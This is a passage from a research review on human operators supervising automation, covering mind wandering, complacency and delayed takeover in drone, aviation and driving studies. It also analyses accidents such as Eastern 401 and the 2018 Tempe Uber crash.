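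Bonifacci and colleagues also found no sign that working memory alters the link between mind wandering and comprehension. But they had the relevant figures for only about a third of their 73 correlations, and those figures described whole groups of readers rather than individuals. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether mind wandering harms comprehension more in people with less working memory.

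### Learning from uneventful experience

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the automation's record matters much more than in the explanations so far. An operator with several tasks checks a reliable machine a little less and spends the time on something else. The operator then knows less about the process, but the machine keeps working and nothing bad happens, so it seems safe to check even less. This loop can continue until the automation fails while the operator isn't looking.

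Even a sensible learner can underestimate the risk of a mistake. A simple way to estimate risk from experience is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. After the drone's first 23 manoeuvres, all correct, an operator using this rule would put the chance of a mistake at 1 in 25, or 4 per cent. The autopilot's actual error rate over the session was 5 in 67, or about 7.5 per cent. The estimate gets worse if the operator never finds out about missed failures, because they are then counted as successes. Someone who checks less would see fewer failures and conclude that there was even less reason to check.

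The model predicts that operators will check less during a run without failures and check more again after they experience a failure. It predicts the largest decline when other tasks compete for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs under such conditions, as it did in the 1993 experiments.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of human performance that reproduces several known findings: complacency, the effect of varying the automation's reliability, and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. The simulated mechanism is therefore a possible explanation, but a different one might produce the same results.

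Two findings are harder to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's loop. In the sampling model's analysis, people monitoring highly reliable automation became more efficient over time. Gouraud reports that automation increased mind wandering regardless of how reliable it was. If minds wandered because people had learned to trust the machine, a less reliable one should have kept them more attentive. The second finding doesn't rule out the loop, though, because the loop doesn't require mind wandering; an operator could also stop checking while absorbed in another part of the job.

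### A common cause

The three effects could also occur together without any of them causing the others. If a job demands little, an operator may become less involved, notice less and think less about what they see. Passivity could have the same effects in a busy job where the machine makes the decisions.

In the best-known version of this idea, *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands less. Most theories of attention assume that capacity is fixed, so an easier task leaves more to spare. If Young and Stanton are right, an operator who has been doing very little would have too little attention available when the automation fails. This would explain why taking work away from people can make their performance worse.

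Their evidence was the driving experiment described earlier, in which drivers needed to look longer at a side task as automation increased. *Malleable attentional resources theory* reports that some of the experiment's four levels of automation also clearly reduced the drivers' workload. But capacity is hard to observe directly. If researchers infer from less efficient performance that capacity has shrunk, they need a separate measure of capacity before they can use the shrinkage to explain the inefficiency.

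Brain responses might provide such a measure. The smaller P3 that Solís-Marcos and colleagues recorded with automation fits the theory, but reduced effort or mind wandering could also explain it. *Going AWOL in the brain* reports a weaker P3 when people's minds wandered during a sustained-attention task, and general drowsiness did not explain it. Solís-Marcos and colleagues did not ask their drivers what they were thinking about.

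Offering people a reward for good performance might distinguish the first two explanations. If they had only been making less effort, the reward should restore their responses almost immediately. If their capacity had shrunk, they would presumably need time on a harder task first. The difference matters when a driver suddenly has to take over, because trying harder would not immediately help a driver whose capacity had shrunk.

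If the effects share a common cause, the link between them should weaken when researchers hold that cause constant. Among operators whose work is equally undemanding, those who are less attentive should not necessarily understand less. Restoring attention alone should also leave understanding poor, because the work would still be undemanding.

One objection is that supervision may be demanding. Solís-Marcos and colleagues distinguish low demand from vigilance, which people often find stressful and mentally tiring. Two quiet monitoring jobs could look the same to an observer even though one leaves its operator with nothing to do and the other is exhausting. Giving the second operator more work could worsen their fatigue.

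### Why an average can hide the risk

Several of these accounts concern what happens in the same operator at the same moment, and average scores are poor evidence of that. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose an operator is disengaged 30 per cent of the time, and is less likely in those moments both to notice a change and to understand a change they have noticed:

| Operator's state | Share of time | Chance of noticing a change | Chance of understanding a noticed change | Chance of noticing and understanding |
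|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 70% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Disengaged | 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Weighting it by the share of time gives the overall chance that the operator understands a change:

(0.70 × 0.855) + (0.30 × 0.42) ≈ 0.72

The overall score of 0.72 in the example averages two different states. The operator understands about six changes in seven when engaged, but fewer than half (0.42) when disengaged. Disengaged moments take up 30 per cent of the time and account for 63 per cent of the failures to understand. If automation tends to fail after a long quiet stretch, when disengagement is more likely, the disengaged score is a better guide to the danger than the overall score.

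Researchers can also learn almost nothing from the average about whether the effects combine. Suppose that lapses in noticing and lapses in understanding each still took up 30 per cent of the time, but occurred independently. The average chance of noticing would be 0.875 and the average chance of understanding a noticed change would be 0.81. The overall chance would be their product, about 0.71, which few experiments could distinguish from 0.72. Researchers have to measure both effects at the same moments to tell the two cases apart.

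Suppose an alarm raises the disengaged operator's chance of noticing a change from 0.70 to 0.95. On a strict serial account, a disengaged operator who notices a change understands it as well as anyone, so the chance of understanding it would rise to the engaged level of 0.855. With the numbers in the table, it would reach only 0.57, because the operator would still often fail to understand a change after noticing it.

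### What each account predicts

More than one account could be true of the same shift. Easy work might reduce an operator's effort, a run without failures might reduce checking, and unrelated thoughts might then fill the time. But the accounts lead to different expectations about which effect comes first, when the effects should occur together and what would help:

| Account | Order | Co-occurrence | Remedy |
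|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | Attention weakens before understanding does | Poor understanding occurs only where the operator has missed something | Make signals easier to notice |
| Cascade | Thoughts drift, processing weakens, understanding suffers, and thoughts drift further | All three effects occur together and grow during a long lapse, especially in tasks where events build on one another | Catch lapses early and help the operator rebuild a picture of the situation |
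| Working memory | Unrelated thoughts come before poor understanding | Understanding suffers during mind wandering even if the operator sees the signal, most of all when there is much to remember | Reduce unrelated thoughts, or display what the operator would otherwise have to remember |
| Uneventful experience | A run without failures comes first, then less checking, then poorer understanding | Checking and understanding decline together when other tasks compete, with or without mind wandering | Let operators experience failures, or return control to them at intervals |
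| Common cause | Low demand or passivity comes first, and the three effects follow in no fixed order | The effects appear in the same conditions, but the link between them weakens when demand and passivity stay constant | Change the job itself, since restoring one effect leaves the others |

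## Do the effects occur together, and when do they come apart?

Several studies have measured at least two of the effects in the same people, so they test these accounts better than studies of a single effect. If involvement, attention and understanding always fell together, the measurements might all reflect the same lapse. Cases where only some of them fall are therefore as informative as cases where they all do.

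### Do operators take in less when their minds wander?

In their 2018 reliability experiment, Gouraud and colleagues had their sixteen volunteers supervise the drone on two days. The autopilot made the 5 mistakes described earlier on one day and chose the wrong side in 27 of its 67 manoeuvres on the other. At each thought probe, the volunteers also used five-point scales to rate their trust in the system and the mental effort the task demanded.

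The volunteers trusted the reliable autopilot more than the unreliable one (average ratings of 3.82 and 2.93) and found the unreliable one slightly more demanding to supervise. But reliability had no detectable effect on how often they had unrelated thoughts (*p* = .52). Across both days, these thoughts made up 30 per cent of answers in the first ten minutes, 33 per cent in the third ten minutes and 47 per cent in the fifth. The volunteers' trust was also no higher when their minds were wandering. Gouraud and colleagues caution that complacency may take longer to develop, since professional operators supervise the same system for thousands of hours.

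The researchers recorded the volunteers' eyes during the ten seconds before each probe. They measured pupil size only while the volunteer was looking at the main screen, since a change in brightness would alter it, and left out any stretch in which the volunteer clicked a button.

| Ten seconds before the probe | On the task | Related thoughts | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 3.93 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
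| Blinks per second | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Rapid eye movements per second | 2.25 | 2.10 | 2.16 |
| Average time looking at one spot (seconds) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Only the pupil and blink measures differed significantly between states. People's eyes kept moving around the screen at much the same rate while they thought about something else, so an eye tracker that recorded only where they looked would probably have missed the lapse. During lapses, people blinked about one extra time every half minute. That is far too few extra blinks to hide much of the display, so they are better seen as a sign of the lapse than as a cause of missed signals.

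Smaller pupils are an ambiguous sign of mind wandering, because other studies have found larger pupils during it. Gouraud and colleagues cite evidence that performance suffers when pupils are either very small or very large, and that small pupils accompany inward thought while large ones accompany outside distractions. They did find smaller pupils during mind wandering twice, including in the experiment that compared manual and automated flight.

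Volunteers also rated the task as less demanding when their minds had wandered, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation for unrelated thoughts. Gouraud and colleagues interpret this as a loss of engagement. However, the volunteers answered the questions about attention and effort together, so those who had just reported unrelated thoughts may have inferred that the task wasn't demanding much, a problem that doesn't affect the pupil measurements.

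The experiment can't show whether volunteers whose minds were wandering caught fewer of the autopilot's mistakes. Only a few probes came soon after a manoeuvre, and in none of those cases had the volunteer missed a mistake, so there were no misses to compare with catches. The paper reports that volunteers detected an average of 23.4 mistakes in the reliable version, which contained only 5, and 4.6 in the unreliable version, which contained 27, so the labels are probably swapped. If so, volunteers caught 92 per cent of the reliable autopilot's mistakes and 87 per cent of the unreliable one's. An orange circle also appeared around an obstacle when the drone got too close, so a volunteer could catch a mistake late without having understood which way the drone should have turned.

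### A weaker response to sound, but no slower reaction

In their 2021 experiment, Gouraud and colleagues played a beep every 20 to 40 seconds during the drone task, and volunteers had one second to press a key. About one beep in three came just before a thought probe. The researchers analysed data from 15 of the 18 people they tested.

Among volunteers supervising automation, the N1, which reflects early perception, was weaker when they were having unrelated thoughts (−6.06 microvolts on average) than when they were focused on the task (−9.39 microvolts). Alpha activity over the visual areas at the back of the head was higher during unrelated thoughts, which Gouraud and colleagues interpret as suppressed vision. Both results fit perceptual decoupling.

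Yet the volunteers didn't react more slowly to the beeps when their minds were wandering, and they responded to 31.3 of 32 beeps on average. The simplest explanation is that the task was too easy. With only one kind of beep and one key, even a weak response in the brain may have been enough to prompt a key press. Gouraud and colleagues propose a harder version with two beeps and two keys, so people would have to identify the sound before pressing a key. That would test whether weaker perception affects anything that depends on it.

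Each volunteer also heard a noise that pulsed 40 times a second throughout the session. The brain's electrical activity follows such a rhythm, so researchers can measure the response continuously. This response was no weaker during mind wandering. Perhaps mind wandering doesn't affect the earliest stages of hearing, or perhaps the volunteers were already suppressing the noise when they were on the task, since the researchers had told them to ignore it.

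The N1 result needs some caution because each person heard 32 beeps, or about ten for each of the three states of mind, and some of the recordings were unusable. The driving study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues had far more. Gouraud's team also measured the N1 later than Solís-Marcos's team did, at 180 to 200 milliseconds after the sound, so the two experiments may not have measured quite the same response.

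By contrast, the P3, which reflects later processing, was larger when people had related thoughts, about their performance or the last obstacle (12.69 microvolts), than when they were on the task (8.20). Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people who were "on the task" were concentrating on the radar screen and shutting out the beeps. If so, full attention to one part of a job reduces attention to the other parts, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

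### Does waiting have the same effect as mind wandering?

Ficarella and colleagues varied how long their twelve volunteers had to wait between judgements. Four numbers on a simplified aircraft display (altitude, speed, heading and flap position) fluctuated slightly all the time. Occasionally the autopilot changed one of them by a larger amount for three seconds. The volunteers had to notice each large change and judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous one, as the autopilot's rule required. For example, if altitude had gone up last time, a rise in speed followed the rule and a fall in speed broke it.

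This task tests memory as well as noticing, because volunteers had to remember the last change to know what the new one meant. The researchers also kept people from using elapsed time as a clue by making short waits much more common than long ones, so that the chance of a change stayed roughly constant from moment to moment. If every wait had been equally common, a change would have become more likely as the seconds passed, and people would have grown readier for it.

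The slopes in their statistical models imply the following differences between the shortest and longest waits, and between the first and last tenths of the session:

| Measure | Wait of 92 seconds compared with 8 | Last tenth of the session compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | About 0.24 seconds slower | No clear change |
| Accuracy | No clear change | No clear change |
| Rapid eye movements | 10% fewer | No clear change |
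| Total time spent looking at fixed spots | 3% more | 6% less |
| Number of blinks | 17% fewer | 64% more |
| Duration of blinks | No clear change | 22% longer |

After a long wait, volunteers scanned the display less and responded more slowly. Late in the session they blinked more and for longer, which suggests tiredness, but they scanned as much and responded as fast as before. This difference suggests that at least two processes were involved. Ficarella and colleagues also point out that a break halfway through may have refreshed the volunteers and hidden some of the effect of time.

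Neither process clearly made the volunteers' judgements worse. They were right about 90 per cent of the time after both long and short waits, but this figure covers only the trials they answered. Ficarella and colleagues report that about 10 per cent went unanswered, although they analysed 1,533 of a possible 1,824 responses, which suggests about 16 per cent. Someone who never noticed a change would usually give no answer, so the accuracy score leaves out many of the most serious lapses. The result shows that people who noticed a change after a long wait usually still knew what it meant.

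Eye behavior during the long waits also differed from what Gouraud's team recorded during mind wandering. People blinked more when their minds wandered, and their rate of eye movement didn't change. During long waits, they blinked less and moved their eyes less. Ficarella and colleagues did not ask people what they were thinking about, so we don't know how often their minds wandered during the waits. Both teams describe their volunteers as disengaged, but the two teams may have studied different states.

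The researchers then tested whether eye movements could predict a slow response. For each person, they trained a classifier on eye movements from the six seconds before each change. At best, it distinguished slow responses from fast ones 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that eye movements carry some information about the operator's state, but a cockpit alarm with that accuracy would be wrong almost as often as right.

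### Pilots whose minds wander when they can afford it

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied monitoring in a busier job. In an airliner, one pilot flies and the other, called the *pilot monitoring*, watches for anything wrong and calls out as the aircraft nears each assigned altitude. Airlines introduced this division of work after the Everglades crash described earlier. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, did the monitoring job in a full-motion simulator. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about.

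They missed 35 of 142 altitude callouts, or one in four. Whether this went with mind wandering depended on the phase of flight. The table shows how many callouts pilots made successfully, according to what they reported thinking about at the next probe:

| Phase of flight | Thinking about the flight | Thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 53 of 58 (91%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Approach | 16 of 23 (70%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

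During the arrival, assigned altitudes follow one another with few gaps. During the approach, the crew often has to wait for air traffic control's next instruction, and the monitoring pilot has no altitude to call out until it comes. Casner and Schooler argue that pilots fitted much of their mind wandering into these breaks, where it did no harm, but that on the arrival some of it happened at times when it was harmful.

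Their figures support this, although pilots seem to have curbed their mind-wandering only modestly when they were needed. They reported unrelated thoughts at 43 per cent of probes during a break and at 30 per cent when a callout was coming up.

The timing makes it difficult to say whether the mind wandering or the callout result came first. Success on a callout was related to mind wandering at the probe after it, but not at the probe before it. On the approach, a pilot who had just made a callout was often free until the next instruction, so success may have led to mind wandering. A lapse that began before the callout and lasted until the probe more easily explains the poor results on the arrival. But the probes were about two minutes apart, so a pilot's mind could have wandered and returned several times in between.

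Pilots' minds wandered less when they were busy, but they also missed callouts more often. When they were talking to someone or operating the aircraft's equipment, they reported unrelated thoughts at 7 of 69 probes (10 per cent), compared with 104 of 242 (43 per cent) when they were just monitoring. They made only 11 of 26 callouts (42 per cent) while busy, compared with 93 of 113 (82 per cent) otherwise. These pilots were involved in the flight and still lost track of its altitude. Of the 35 missed callouts, 12 happened when the pilot was neither mind wandering nor visibly doing another task.

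The study also contains some of the best evidence that a person's role affects involvement. Each pilot flew some segments and monitored others. At the highest level of automation, both jobs consist mostly of watching the machine. Even so, unrelated thoughts made up 21 per cent of answers from pilots who were flying and 41 per cent from the same pilots when they were monitoring. The time they spent talking or using equipment didn't differ significantly between the roles. Whether the other pilot used the automation or flew by hand also made no significant difference to the monitoring pilot. Having someone else in charge seems to have been enough to let the mind wander, with or without automation.

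### Alarms missed by people who are working hard

Busy pilots may miss alarms as well as altitudes. Accident investigators have found crews who didn't react to a loud alarm, and researchers call the failure to notice a clearly audible sound *inattentional deafness*. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues, 2015), students watched short clips of a landing display and decided whether the aircraft could land, while also reporting a particular tone. On easy trials, the decision depended on two moving cursors. On hard trials, students also had to consider heading, magnetic deviation and wind, which changed the cursors' allowed range.

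Hard and easy trials came in an unpredictable order, so lower motivation during a long difficult stretch can't explain the results. Everyone in the analysis had detected at least 95 per cent of the target tones when they had nothing else to do, but they missed more than 31 per cent on the hard trials. Their later brain response, the P300 (or P3), was much smaller on hard trials than on easy ones, while the early N100 (or N1) was unaffected.

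Participants may have noticed some of the missed tones and then forgotten them. They had to wait until the clip ended, answer the landing question and then report the tone, all within two seconds. But the weaker P300 occurred as the tone played, which suggests that the hard task reduced processing before people had a chance to forget.

In Gouraud's experiment, mind wandering weakened the early response to a beep but not the later one. Giraudet and colleagues found the reverse under heavy workload. The two kinds of lapse may therefore interfere with hearing at different stages, with mind wandering reducing how strongly the sound registers and a demanding task leaving too little capacity to deal with it. However, some studies of mind wandering in tasks other than supervision found that both responses were weaker. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of lapse in the same operators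 with the same sounds.

*The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* extends the concern about missed alarms to air traffic controllers, whose work is visually and mentally demanding. It also explains that such brain recordings can't yet provide a practical warning system, because the brain's response to a single alarm is hard to separate from its other activity while someone is working. According to *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, studies in simulators and real aircraft suggest that people miss alarms because their central mental resources are limited. An operator can run short of those resources without being bored, passive or distracted by private thoughts.

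### Drivers who watched the hazard and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found a more worrying separation between the effects on a test track in Sweden. In the study, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly behind another car. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. For 76 of the drivers, the automation neither braked nor warned them, so they had to steer or brake themselves.

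These 76 drivers knew they were responsible. Some had read a manual about the system's limitations, and the others had attended a half-hour lesson that included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. They also received a reminder whenever they looked away from the road for too long. Even so, 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the object.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the video of the same 76 drivers and found that all but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed.

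On this evidence, the drivers understood the road but not the automation. They saw an object in their lane but wrongly predicted how the car would respond. In terms of situation awareness, they failed at projection (level 3) because they misunderstood the system (level 2). Asking them only about the traffic would not have revealed this.

The result may not be purely a failure of understanding, for two reasons. First, a driver can look at the road without seeing what is there. Ten of the drivers who crashed said they hadn't perceived the object when it was visible for a few seconds earlier, as the cars came over a crest, although their eyes were on the road. Second, many had been less attentive long before the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked relatively little at the road during the half-hour drive.

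Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns associated with crashing later: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to the reminders, and keeping the gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road. The third pattern would look like excellent attention if researchers measured only the time with eyes on the road. Combined, the three patterns distinguished very well between drivers who crashed and those who didn't, far better than the eye data in Ficarella's study distinguished slow responses from fast ones. But half an hour of behaviour gives a classifier much more data than six seconds, and one built from 54 drivers may do less well with new ones.

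The drivers rated their trust after the event, and Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the outcome may have influenced their answers. A driver who had just hit the inflatable car without braking had good reason to report trusting the automation. The earlier inattention is harder to dismiss, because cameras recorded it before anyone knew who would crash. It suggests that drivers may begin to look at the road less and expect too much of the automation together over an uneventful drive, even if they are looking straight ahead at the end.

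*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar gap between looking and acting in a driving simulator. People supervising a car that steered itself were not reliably slower to look at hazards than people driving by hand, but they were significantly slower to start steering or braking. They may have been waiting to see what the car would do, or needed time to get their hands back to the wheel.

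People can even compensate for losing control by changing where they look. They look further around a bend when the car is steering, and *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* offers an explanation. People who steer can predict the car's path from the steering inputs they have just made. People who aren't steering lack this information, so they are less certain where the car is going, and looking further ahead may help. If so, losing control changed how the drivers paid attention but did not reduce it.

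### What has each study measured?

The experiments rarely measure all three effects. Gouraud's team asked volunteers what they were thinking about and recorded their eye or brain activity, but did not test what they knew about the drone. In the test-track study, researchers recorded where drivers looked and asked what they had expected, but not whether their minds had wandered. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (2024) comes closer because it combines freeze questions, participants' ratings of their own awareness, eye movements and performance, but the ratings cover how well participants thought they understood the situation, not how involved they felt.

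| Study | Involvement | Sensory attention | Comprehension | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouraud and colleagues, reliability (16 people) | Reported thoughts, felt demand | Pupils, blinks, eye movements | Not measured | Unrelated thoughts came with smaller pupils, more blinks and lower felt demand, but normal scanning |
| Gouraud and colleagues, brain recording (15 people) | Reported thoughts | N1, P3, alpha, reactions to beeps | Not measured | Unrelated thoughts came with a weaker N1 and more alpha, but normal reactions |
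| Ficarella and colleagues (12 people) | Length of wait, as a substitute | Eye movements, response time | Partly, through judgements about a rule | Long waits reduced scanning and speed, but not the accuracy of the answers given |
| Casner and Schooler (16 pilots) | Reported thoughts, role | Altitude callouts | Not measured | Mind wandering went with missed callouts on arrival but not on approach; other tasks reduced both wandering and callouts |
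| Giraudet and colleagues (15 people) | Not measured, but the task was demanding | Tone detection, N100, P300 | Landing decisions | Heavy workload led to missed tones and a weaker P300 |
| Victor and colleagues and Pipkorn and colleagues (76 drivers) | Not measured directly | Direction of gaze | Expectation of what the car would do, reported afterwards | Drivers watched the road, but 28% crashed, nearly all expecting the car to act |

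The weakest link in the table is between mind wandering and comprehension. One piece of evidence is a questionnaire in Gouraud's thesis, in which pilots who were more prone to unrelated thoughts also reported more problems with their autopilots. But the pilots reported both from memory, and someone who readily admits to daydreaming may also readily admit to being confused by a machine. Frequent trouble with an autopilot also isn't evidence of what the pilot was thinking when it occurred.

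### Which accounts fit the pattern?

The strict serial account, in which weaker perception is the only cause of poor understanding, fits the evidence least well. In the test-track study, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter still crashed. Some may not have registered the object when they first saw it, which would fit the account. However, the object was in full view during the last three seconds, and several drivers said they saw it and waited for the car to respond, so seeing it better would not have been enough for them.

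The first step of the cascade has better support, because reports of unrelated thoughts coincided with a weaker early response to sound and signs of suppressed vision in the same people. But none of these experiments tests whether weaker processing leads to poorer understanding, or whether poorer understanding makes the mind wander more. The normal reactions to beeps show that a real lapse need not do measurable harm when the task is simple. Casner and Schooler's pilots show that a lapse can also be harmless because it comes at a quiet moment.

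The evidence for the working-memory account is stronger when another task competes for capacity than when unrelated thoughts do. Missed tones and missed callouts fit the idea of limited capacity, but in those cases another part of the job was using it. Ficarella's volunteers had to remember the direction of the last change for up to a minute and a half, which should have given unrelated thoughts time to displace it. When they answered, they were still accurate. A single direction, up or down, may be too easy to remember, so a fairer test would ask people to remember several things and also ask about their thoughts.

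The idea that uneventful experience teaches people to stop checking fits the drivers better than the drone volunteers. After half an hour of almost perfect driving, drivers who had been told about the car's limits still expected it to avoid an obstacle. For sixteen of them, the car had even drifted into the next lane halfway through. Six of the sixteen did not intervene in the drift, and five later hit the bag, so seeing one failure was not enough to keep everyone alert to a different one. In the drone task, a large difference in reliability changed trust but not mind wandering. Trust may therefore affect what operators expect of a machine and how often they check it, but not whether their minds wander.

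Undemanding or passive work could explain both why unrelated thoughts became more common over a session with either autopilot and why pilots' minds wandered twice as often when someone else was flying. But it can't be the only cause of weak attention, because Giraudet's participants missed tones when they were working hardest. Ficarella's two eye patterns also don't look like one underlying state that gets worse with boredom.

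Together, the findings suggest that operators can fail in at least three ways. Their minds can wander, and they then process sights and sounds less; they can be so occupied with one part of the job that they miss another; or they can see what is happening but misjudge what the machine will do. The first two are mainly failures of attention and the third is mainly a failure of understanding, although the drivers' behaviour suggests that poor attention earlier in a drive may contribute to it. Mind wandering has no clear connection with the second or third.

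## What happens when the operator has to take over?

A takeover can begin with an alert, with the operator's own decision to step in, or with a failure that comes without warning. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Drivers took over when they expected the car to fail, when it steered erratically or ran a red light, and when they thought it was upsetting a passenger or another road user. Sometimes the system switched itself off, and the drivers never learned why.

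After an unannounced failure, the operator still has to notice that something is wrong, look in the right place, get their hands on the controls, understand what is happening and choose an action that helps. Drivers who step in because trouble looks likely have already completed most of the mental steps.

### How long does each stage take?

Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed. On certain highways it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes data from earlier in one of the journeys, when the car twice displayed an alert to hold the wheel. Both times the driver was applying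 force to it within two seconds. The alert told him exactly what to do, so these response times don't show how long he would have needed to understand the traffic.

A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, comes closer to measuring the later stages. People drove by hand and sometimes glanced at something inside the car. Occasionally, a hazard began to enter their path just after they looked up, about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and sometimes collided.

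At 75 mph, a car covers about 17 metres in that extra half second. All these drivers were already steering and looking at the road when the hazard appeared, so they probably didn't spend the time moving their eyes or hands. Those who had looked away for longer may have needed to update their picture of the road, or may still have been thinking about what they had seen inside the car.

Expectation also affects how much a driver notices in a brief look. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people watched very short clips of driving, half of which contained an obvious hazard, such as something entering their lane. To detect the hazards with 80 per cent accuracy, younger people needed about a quarter of a second and older people a little under half a second. When Kosovicheva and colleagues put hazards in only 1 per cent of scenes, people missed 57 per cent of them. Someone supervising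 a car on an empty highway is much closer to the situation in the second study.

Drivers can therefore regain their understanding of the situation later than they return their eyes to the road and their hands to the wheel, but the delay is not fixed. In the simulated hands-off driving described earlier, drivers were slower to act on hazards but not reliably slower to look at them. A slow response alone doesn't show whether a driver is still working out the scene or has understood it and is waiting for the car to brake.

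### Eastern Air Lines 401, 1972

The crew of this Lockheed L-1011 were busy throughout the minutes before they crashed. As they prepared to land at Miami, a green light that should have confirmed that the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. (Gouraud and colleagues describe the crew as focused on a red light, which doesn't match the official account.) They abandoned the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west in the dark while they tried to solve the problem. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) gives the sequence almost to the second:

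| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:36:04 | The captain tells the first officer, who is flying, to engage the autopilot |
| 23:38:34 | For the second time, the captain sends the second officer below the flight deck to check the nose wheel by eye |
| 23:38:56 | The captain and first officer begin two minutes of discussion about the jammed light fitting |
| 23:40:38 | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet from its selected altitude |
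| 23:41:40 | An air traffic controller asks how things are coming along |
| 23:42:05 | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 23:42:07 | The first officer asks whether they are still at 2,000 feet |
| 23:42:12 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

The recordings are good evidence of the loss of attention. Nobody mentioned the chime or corrected the descent that followed. The crew had 94 seconds between the chime and the impact, and they could have climbed away for most of that time. The NTSB concluded that preoccupation with the nose wheel had distracted them from their instruments. Their conversation supports this, but we can't tell from it whether they failed to hear the chime or heard it and gave it no thought.

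The crew were working hard on a problem that could have affected the landing, and their recorded conversation was about the aircraft, so there is no sign that they had lost interest in the flight. Their lapse was more like that of Giraudet's participants, who missed tones while making difficult landing decisions, than that of Gouraud's volunteers, whose thoughts drifted from a quiet display.

The recording also gives unusually direct evidence of what the first officer understood. Five seconds before impact, he was still asking whether the aircraft was at 2,000 feet. He had noticed that something was wrong but did not yet know how wrong. The flight recorder showed the control columns nose-up when the aircraft hit the ground, so one of the pilots may have started to pull up. If so, the crew went from first suspicion to action in no more than seven seconds, after missing the descent for at least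 a minute and a half.

The controller who called the crew had seen the correct altitude but misjudged what it meant, whereas the pilots hadn't responded to the signal at all. Seconds before the call, his display had shown the aircraft at 900 feet. He later testified that he had no doubt about its safety at that moment. Brief errors in the displayed altitude were not uncommon, and he would have needed more than one sweep of the radar to confirm a real descent. He called because the aircraft was nearing the edge of his airspace.

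### Mont Sainte-Odile, 1992

Gouraud and colleagues, citing the French investigators, blame the descent of the Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg on a number the crew had entered in the wrong units. Endsley lists such confusion only as a possible factor.

A wrong setting doesn't prove that the pilots were confused about the mode. They might have known which mode they were in and dialled the wrong number by accident.

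Gouraud and colleagues present the accident as an example of operators omitting their usual checks, and the claim that attention also failed rests largely on that omission. A proper check would probably have revealed the mistake, but pilots who felt sure of the mode might have looked at the number and seen nothing wrong with it. There is even less evidence of reduced involvement, since choosing a rate of descent is part of actively managing a flight. The accident is therefore a plausible example of poor comprehension, but it doesn't show how all three effects combine.

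### Tempe, 2018

In Tempe, Arizona, an operator was supervising an experimental self-driving Volvo that belonged to Uber, and a camera inside the car recorded where she was looking. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, at night and away from any crosswalk.

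The automated system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to make an emergency stop to make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene. The company had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving.

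TTNews, a transport news outlet, reports that the operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final look down began six seconds before impact, just before the system first detected the woman, and lasted five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

The operator turned the wheel about a second after looking up. That is faster than the average responses in Horrey and Wickens's simulator, though the situations differed. The decisive delay came before she looked up. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Her recorded gaze is therefore enough to explain the late response, without assuming that she misunderstood the car.

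The reason she was looking down is less certain. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that police had determined she was watching a television programme. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But an operator might watch a programme because she trusts the car, is bored, or expects nobody to check on her. The NTSB also blamed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators, which makes the last possibility hard to dismiss.

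### The BlueCruise crashes, 2024

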